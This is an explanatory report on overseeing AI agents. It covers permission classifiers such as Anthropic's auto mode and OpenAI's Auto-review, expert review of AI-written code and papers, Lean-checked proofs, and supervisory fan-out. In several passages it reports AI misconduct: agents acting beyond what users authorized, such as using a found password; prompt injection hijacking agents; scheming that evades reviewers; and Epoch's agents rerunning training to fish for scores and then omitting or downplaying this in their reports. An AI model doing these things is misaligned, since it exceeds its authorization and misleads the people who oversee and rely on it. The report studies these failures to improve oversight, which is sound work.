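The second look also clears some actions that the first pass was right to stop. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The first pass missed 6.6% of these and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected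 the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed some of the actions it should have stopped.

When dangerous actions are rare, a classifier that blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions can still block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 9, it would also block about 40 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, would be below 20%. Users can tolerate this because a mistaken block doesn't end the session. The agent learns that the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic reports that about 10% of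 sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but the calculation above suggests that many of those blocks could be false alarms.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode's verdicts with people's on the same dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding task in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text was changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

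The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked it in 937, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command would appear. If fast clickers got through more prompts before seeing it, part of the drop reflects differences between testers. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Giving people fewer prompts might bring the share who don't approve it back to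 17%, which is still very low.

The low catch rate may be largely due to the setting. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, with no customer data or colleagues to protect. Someone paid to finish a task in a test environment may reasonably assume that nothing there can do real harm. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably look harder, though they may also have clicked through thousands of prompts in earlier months. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should, if anything, have made them more careful.

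Anthropic makes the product that did well, and it commissioned the study to support making auto mode the default. It describes the commands as clearly dangerous but does not report how many different ones it used, and a classifier built to block a certain kind of command will do well on a test made up of that kind. It also does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. The gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these problems to fully explain, but the 13.6% figure comes from paid testers in an artificial setting and may be far off for developers in general.

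### What a second reviewer adds

It seems natural to run a command only if both the classifier and the person allow it. Anthropic's counts let us work out how much this would help. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
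| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. Adding the person raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would require somebody to answer every prompt in every session.

In general, if the first reviewer catches a share *c* of the dangerous commands, and the second catches a share *s* of those the first one missed, the joint catch rate is

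*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*.

A second reviewer's overall catch rate therefore matters less than the share they catch of what the first reviewer misses. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 14.6%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5.2%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 13.6% of its misses, and the joint rate would have been 90.5%. The testers added little mainly because they caught so few commands of any kind, and their tendency to miss the same commands as the classifier cut that small gain by more than half. Both reviewers are likely to let through the dangerous commands that look most like ordinary work.

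The same formula shows when a second reviewer is worth having. A much better human reviewer, who caught 60% of dangerous commands and whose mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, would raise the joint rate from 89% to nearly 96%. That gain is less than 7 percentage points, but it would remove more than half of the remaining misses. The gain also depends on which reviewer is already in place. For a team that relies on people alone, adding the classifier would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6%, because the classifier catches 88% of the dangerous commands that people miss.

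A second reviewer with different information is more likely to miss different things. When the AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private. On a fresh set of attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original missed, but missed about 2% of those the original caught. Half is far more than the 5% of misses that a person caught on a second look, although the attacks differed from the commands that the testers saw, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

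People can also know things that the classifier doesn't. Employees had refused some of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, so a person may well have caught a few of the actions that the classifier missed. An employee may know, for example, that a folder with an ordinary name holds the only copy of last year's results. The testers in the experiment couldn't use that kind of knowledge because they had never seen the project before.

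### Fewer and clearer prompts

Another way to combine the two is to have the classifier flag suspicious actions and a person decide on those. This spares the person most of the prompts, but they may approve many of the dangerous actions the classifier catches. In the experiment, only 137 dangerous commands were refused by both the classifier and the testers. If the testers had reviewed only the commands the classifier flagged, and had answered as they did in the study, the system would have stopped only those 137, or 13% of the dangerous commands.

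Users who see only a few prompts might answer them more carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that a system that asks about more actions can be less safe. To illustrate this with the testers' results, suppose a filter shows the user 90% of dangerous commands and hardly anything else, and that this keeps the user at the 17% catch rate from early in a session. The user would then stop about 15% of all dangerous commands, compared with an eventual rate of about 5% if the system asked about everything. That is three times as many, but most dangerous commands would still run.

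Other evidence suggests people can do much better than this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the task, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

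Those participants had only 18 prompts to answer, each in plain language, and no other work in between. The actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some people may have wanted them. For example, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the share blocked rises to about 68%. Yan's result and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that what people see and what else they are doing contribute a lot to a catch rate as low as 13.6%.

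Yan also tested having a model screen the actions first. For a second group of participants, the model let 8 harmless actions through and passed on the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. This group approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% in the group that answered all 18 prompts, so seeing fewer prompts did not make people stricter. The prompts described each action neutrally, without warning that it might exceed the task, so a design that explains the model's concern could do better.

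A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, putting off decisions they could have made with "never" while they had time to think. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who answered every prompt.

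### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

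This evidence is observational, since users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may have had more opportunities to cause serious harm. People who switched to auto mode early may also have been more experienced.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to compare. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report what proportion of sessions it flagged in each mode. The figures are therefore consistent with auto mode preventing harm, and give some reassurance that it isn't much worse than manual approval, but they can't show that it cuts harm by more than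 half.

### From 720 prompts to 3

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, also replaces the person who answers the prompt with a model. *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same. When the agent needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, a separate reviewing agent considers what the user asked for, the security rules and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the request and gives its reasons. It can approve a risky action if the user has clearly authorized it. If it refuses, the working agent has to find a safer way or stop and ask the user.

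Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to approve or refuse all 720 actions.

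The sandbox accounts for most of the reduction in interruptions because it handled almost 93% of the actions before any reviewer saw them. Auto-review then cut the remaining interruptions by a factor of 240. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and notes that the ratios depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox settings. A team whose agents constantly use outside services would send far more actions to review.

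The snapshot doesn't show whether the verdicts were right. To test this, Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on artificial cases, because really dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. It refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by certain kinds of prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a file or web page to take over the agent. The second figure falls to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious.

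If all seven refusals in the snapshot were correct and Auto-review catches 90.3% of dangerous actions in real use, there would have been about 7.75 dangerous actions, of which it missed about 0.75, or fewer than one in 10,000 of all actions. That rate may be negligible for one developer, but a company whose agents take a million actions a day would let through about 75 dangerous ones. Both assumptions are doubtful, since some of the refusals may have been false alarms and real cases may be harder to catch than artificial ones.

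An outside test, commissioned by Anthropic and run by Trajectory Labs, had less favorable results. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer cut successful attacks by a little over two thirds. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models doing the work, and the test offers little evidence about auto mode's classifier. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, which had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

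### What the filters cannot see

Auto-review examines an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, so it didn't review the 9,280 actions that stayed inside. Auto mode likewise leaves reads and most edits within the project unreviewed. This is reasonable as long as the boundary is in the right place, but the reviewing model can't correct a sandbox that is too wide. If the developer in the delivery example had put a folder of real customer orders inside the sandbox, the agent could have changed or deleted them without Auto-review checking the action.

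Both systems also judge actions with limited knowledge of how or why the agent chose them. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of the agent's commands, so if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions, because such a model's requests may look harmless. They recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning.

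Neither system checks whether the work is right, so neither would have caught the invoice mistake in the delivery example. Filters may even add to the work of finding such mistakes. Anthropic reports that, within business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. Part of that difference may come from which people choose to use auto mode, but somebody still has to review the extra code.

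## Experts judging finished code, research and proofs

Developers often judge an agent's finished work quickly, using shortcuts such as whether it passes tests. Experts who read the work carefully can show what these shortcuts miss. In 2026, several groups of researchers asked experts to judge AI-written code and research papers. Mathematicians, meanwhile, had to decide how much of an AI-written proof they still needed to read once a computer had checked it.

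### 296 AI-written changes and 47 human ones

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, published a study of how maintainers judge AI-written code. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. METR recruited four maintainers from three projects: scikit-learn (a machine learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing framework).

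The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that people reported and fixed in open-source projects. A model tries to fix each problem, and an automatic grader runs tests on the result. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the grader. They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which changes came from people. For each change, the maintainers decided whether to merge it or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason if they turned it down.

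METR's main result is that the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the merge rates by 0.68, which counts the human acceptance rate as 100%. Before this adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that passed the grader | 58 | 58 |
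| Changes that maintainers would merge | 23 | 23 ÷ 0.68 = 34 |
| Gap | 35 | 24 |

The adjustment leaves the 58 unchanged because 100% of the human changes pass the grader. Maintainers would have rejected about 60% of the passing changes as submitted, or about 41% after the adjustment. METR describes this share as roughly half.

The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than METR's error margins imply, because they leave out the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate. With only 47 human changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The gap would shrink to about 15 points at 54% and grow to about 29 at 80%.

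### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main kinds. Some changes had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The most serious failures were changes that passed the tests but didn't fix the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, notes that these basic errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

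The mix of failures differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus replaced many test failures with working code of poor quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved the quality. A team that tracked only the grader's scores would have noticed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement but largely missed Claude 4.5 Sonnet's.

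METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. In this sample, then, the tests were reliable for rejecting changes but not for accepting them. These tests came from the projects themselves, and a pass may mean even less when an agent writes its own tests.

### What it means that a third of the human changes failed

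The projects had originally merged all 47 human-written changes, but the four maintainers would have merged only about 32. The maintainers may have had stricter standards than their predecessors, or the projects' conventions may have changed since. They also reviewed old versions of the code without the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR can't separate these causes, and its adjustment is based on the assumption that maintainers would reject equally good AI-written changes at the same rate.

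Most of the disagreement seems to have been about minor fixes. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge. So about half of the roughly 15 changes they rejected were nearly ready in their view, and the other half had larger problems.

Experts in other fields disagree at least as much. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. For example, if each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and 12 of these are the same, they disagree on 24 papers, 12 accepted only by the first and 12 only by the second. That overlap is still better than chance, since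 two committees picking 24 papers each at random would have about six in common.

METR resubmitted only changes that had already been merged, so its 68% corresponds to the 50% of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted. The maintainers look more consistent than the conference reviewers, but that may only be because software projects accept a larger share of submissions, which makes agreement more likely.

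One maintainer's rejection is weak evidence that code is faulty, because the same maintainers reject about a third of the code that their own projects once accepted. Requiring a second approval would reject even more of it. If two reviewers each accepted 68% of such changes and their objections were unrelated, only 46% would pass both reviews.

Disagreement can't explain the whole gap between the grader and the maintainers, though. The same maintainers judged the human changes and the 265 AI-written ones without being told the source, and all the changes had passed the same tests. They accepted 68% of the human changes and about 40% of the AI-written ones, whereas strict or inconsistent reviewers would reject both kinds equally often. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the maintainers may have recognized some of the old fixes or guessed from the style which changes came from a model.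 But their objections that a change doesn't solve the problem are the study's clearest evidence that tests let faulty code through, because these objections depend less on taste than objections to style do.

### One attempt by older models

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025 and had one attempt at each problem, with no chance to respond to a maintainer's objections. The human fixes were final versions, which their authors had been able to revise in response to feedback. In a real review process, many of the agents' rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision.

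Models have also improved a great deal since. METR usually measures them by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if the model succeeds at it half the time. METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes when the grader judged the work but only 8 minutes when the maintainers did, and called both estimates rough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, a model's time horizon would grow from 8 minutes to 50 in less than ten months. Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, makes a similar argument in a quote in The Decoder and expects even tenfold gaps to close fast.

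But the 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers. Maintainers will accept newer models' solutions to problems that defeated older models, but newer models will also attempt longer problems, where reviewers may well again reject work that passes the tests. METR found weak signs that merge rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR considered only the best model at each point in time.

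Some later evidence covers current models, though not on code from open-source projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard for employees' work.

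### Does delegating weaken the reviewer?

The four maintainers knew their projects well, an advantage that developers may lose if they delegate most of the coding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students.

The students had 50 minutes to build a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. The researchers randomly gave half of them an agent that edited the code directly. The others got a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the students took an unannounced 12-question quiz about their own code. They could see only the snippets of it included in the questions.

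| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% in the second row, so the students who had used the agent could barely recognize the code they had just submitted. But the last row shows that they could predict the effect of a change about as well as the other students. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves without learning its code.

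Students with more background knowledge understood their code better in both groups. But in the agent group, they did not submit better code than the novices, so a teacher or manager could not have told from the finished websites which students understood their code.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game, all using the chatbot this time. The agent group did no worse, because two effects roughly cancelled out. Students who had used the agent started from more complete code, which raised their scores by about 18 points, but their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These estimates come from a statistical model of a small sample, so the exact numbers are unreliable. The loss of understanding may not show as long as an agent keeps the code in good shape.

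Careful reviewing seemed to help somewhat. The seven students who at least sometimes accepted the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who sometimes accepted edits automatically by sending their next request. But the first group also knew more to begin with, and it still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%.

The experiment measured understanding, not the ability to find faults, so it doesn't give a catch rate. But understanding can help people find faults. The developer in the delivery example caught the invoice mistake by remembering that a second copy of the rule existed. The first row of the table measures something close to this, and the agent group did only moderately worse there. The students, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, had little at stake in the code. It is not yet known how much understanding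 professionals lose over months of delegating, and Balepur and colleagues recommend studying this with repeated quizzes over several projects.

### Two research projects and their original authors

Research is harder to review than a bug fix because no test can establish whether a paper is worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as if they were NeurIPS submissions, because they knew the questions well. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble the data it was prepared for.

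The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and more money for experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, including literature reviews, repairs to their computing environment and hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the choices of method "bizarre" and the writing "dense and heavily hedged". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected to its central inference. The agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The experiments might all be correct, so a reviewer could rerun the code and find nothing wrong, even though the conclusion doesn't follow from the results.

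Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered their paper's question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers would be. Each paper also had only one reviewer. The disagreement in the NeurIPS experiments matters less here, since it mostly affects papers near the borderline and these two were far below it. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, failed in much the same ways. Stronger models have come out since, and two projects are too few to show how often agents fail at research.

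Each agent could send drafts to a second model acting as a referee. The referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the experts. Africa wrote that the personality traits in the study "appear hand-picked", and the AI referee had used the same word. But the referee mixed serious objections with trivial ones in long lists, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When an outside reviewing tool was more lenient, the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

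Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a referee that rejects everything would have looked just as good as the AI referee. Testing whether an AI could do the experts' job requires papers of varying quality, which *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* uses. It compares the scores that human reviewers and an AI reviewing tool gave to accepted and rejected papers. The human scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points on average, and the tool's by only 0.25. This comparison overstates the human advantage, because human scores help decide which papers get accepted. Still, a tool that rates accepted and rejected papers almost the same is of little use for sorting them.

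Expert review is slow, however. Kirgis and colleagues write that grading at this depth takes specialists days per paper, which is why they studied only two papers. The agents' prose slowed the work further, and the researchers had to ask for a more readable version before sending the papers to the graders. If an agent needs six days to produce a paper and a reviewer needs two to grade it, one reviewer can keep up with at most three agents, and few research groups can spare people who have already spent months on the same question.

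### Reports that overstated the results

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

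Both agents reported more than that. Unable to make progress, they reran almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Reporting only the best run can make even a useless method look like an improvement. If results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' records show that both recognized the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

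A person who reviewed only the finished report would have had little chance of noticing the reruns, which were visible in the logs. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, and Owen and Bye conclude that this undercuts the value of using AI for research. Output review here has to include the record of how the agent produced its output, and that record is usually far longer than the output.

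Only one of the two studies found inflated results, possibly because their agents had different goals. Epoch's agents had a number to beat, and repeating runs is an easy way to get a higher one. Kirgis and colleagues asked their agents for a good paper, a goal with no such shortcut, and the agents produced honest negative results that nobody wanted to publish.

### Checking the statement instead of the proof

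In mathematics, a computer can take over most of the checking. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which computer scientists had based many results about which problems are hard. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a long list of simple conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the model's algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly like

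2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)),

up to a constant in the exponent and some less important factors. Divided by *n*, this exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*, however small. That refutes the hypothesis.

The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which people or models can write proofs that a program can check step by step. A reader who trusts the program does not have to follow the argument, but someone still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses match what the mathematicians meant. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) considers a mismatch the main risk, ahead of bugs in Lean, and mentions a paper whose authors argue that one of the formal versions does not match the written proof.

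If the formal version of the delivery rule contained such a mistake and required free delivery for orders of "more than 50" euros, a computer could verify a flawless proof that the faulty checkout code was correct. Definitions are harder to get right in complexity theory, because a statement about running time has to specify what counts as a step. If a definition counted a call to another program as one step, however long that program ran, then trying every assignment would count as fast and the hypothesis could be "refuted" in one line. People rarely think about such details when working on paper. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a claim about running time that is "painfully obviously true" to a reader but very complicated to write in Lean.

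In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider did this kind of check a day after the announcement. Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended result, without judging the proof, and found the statement correct, though for a somewhat weaker bound than the one in the paper. Only someone who knows the subject would see that the difference doesn't affect the refutation, since any exponent that grows more slowly than *n* is enough.

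Szeider also worked out that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Neither the theorem nor its proof mentions this. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm has no practical use, although the refutation stands.

When a model has written the code for a proof labelled "checked in Lean", a reader still has to make sure that the final theorem doesn't depend on extra assumptions or on a placeholder where part of the proof should be. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, describes tests that readers should run on AI-written code, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically. It also mentions that Lean had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that can let a checker accept a false proof. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about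 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Even so, reading only the statement and its definitions saves a great deal of work. They may fill a page or two when the proof fills a hundred, and the effort of reading them doesn't grow with the length of the proof. The saving is seldom as large for ordinary software. A full description of what an online shop should do would be nearly as long as the program, and it could leave out the invoices just as the tests did. Research papers are even harder to check this way, because nobody can write down in advance what would make a conclusion worth having.

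Mathematicians are reading the proof anyway. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions that are easier to follow but don't achieve the best bound. OpenAI is working with three complexity theorists, two of whom introduced the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and study the original proof. According to Computational Complexity, most of the papers OpenAI released were hard to read even for experts, and people will probably be slow to produce clearer accounts of them.

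## How many machines one person can supervise

How many AI agents one person can keep busy depends on how long each agent works alone and how long it then needs the person's attention. Robotics researchers worked out this relationship in the 2000s for operators of several robots or drones, and it applies to AI agents with a few changes.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on the robot to bring it back to its best performance.

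Suppose a robot can work alone for 30 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention. While it works, the operator has time to give three other robots ten seconds each, and then the first one needs help again. The operator can therefore manage four robots. In general,

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1,

where the 1 is the robot the operator started with.

Neglect time can vary for the same robot. An operator who accepts worse performance can leave the robot alone for longer, and the robot needs help sooner in a cluttered building than in an empty hall.

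In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) divide activity time by interaction time instead. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anybody is watching. They first tried to measure neglect time by placing robots at random in a maze and timing how long the robots kept going. This overestimated how long operators left the robots alone, because people stepped in early when they saw a dead end coming, or set only nearby goals when they didn't trust the robot with distant ones. A developer who watches an agent work is in a similar position, since the agent is active but the developer isn't free to do anything else.

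If a machine stops working while the operator attends to it, the two formulas give results that differ by one, because Olsen and Wood count only the machines that are working, while Crandall and colleagues also count the one the operator is attending to.

### What robot and drone operators managed

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with races. Eight people competed for cash prizes, each using 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. One type of robot stopped at every obstacle, a second bounced off and tried to continue, and a third planned a path around the obstacles it could sense.

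| Robot | Average number kept moving, many obstacles | Average number kept moving, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The estimated effort per interaction was about the same for all three types of robot, so most of the improvement came from robots that kept going for longer. Operators kept 5.1 of the planning robots moving, but only 4.0 when a smaller display made them scroll around the maze. Olsen and Wood also describe a plateau beyond which extra robots don't improve the result and may make it worse by taking up the operator's attention.

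Crandall and colleagues tested whether the two times could predict how well a team of robots would do. They measured the times with 13 people and then had 24 others manage three robots each. The predicted finishing times were mostly close to the actual ones. In the more complicated mazes, though, people whose robots needed directions at every junction finished sooner than predicted. They spread the robots out, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any target, whereas the prediction treats each robot as having a separate job.

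Machines also lose time when the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on missions against enemy air defences. The drones waited mostly because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention, for example when someone forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling. Such lapses made up 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. In the harder sessions, including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

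The 36% drop occurred with the most automated software, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Operators who used it spent so long perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A developer with an elaborate dashboard of agents could plausibly make the same mistake. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

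### Six agents and 27 accepted results

Suppose an agent works alone for 45 minutes, and a person then needs 9 minutes to review the result and give feedback or a new task. Fan-out is 45 / 9 + 1 = 6. At any moment, five agents are working and the person is dealing with the sixth.

In an eight-hour day, the person completes about 53 reviews. If half of them end in acceptance, that makes about 27 accepted results, with an average of 18 minutes of the person's time for each. A seventh agent would lengthen every cycle from 54 minutes to 63, and the agents would wait for the extra 9 minutes. The person would still complete about 53 reviews and accept about 27 results.

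This calculation holds only if every run and every review takes exactly the average time, the tasks don't depend on each other, and agents never stop halfway to ask a question. Finished work must also be ready when the day starts, and every review must have the same chance of ending in acceptance, however often the agent has revised the work.

Eight hours of uninterrupted reviewing is probably the least realistic assumption. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A developer who can read attentively for only three hours a day completes 20 reviews and accepts 10 results. Two or three agents can supply that much work.

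### Why waits grow sharply near full load

Real runs and reviews vary in length, so several agents sometimes finish together and at other times none do. The simplest queueing model has results arriving at random and one reviewer taking them in order, with review times that also vary randomly around an average of 9 minutes. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

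*u* / (1 − *u*) × 9 minutes.

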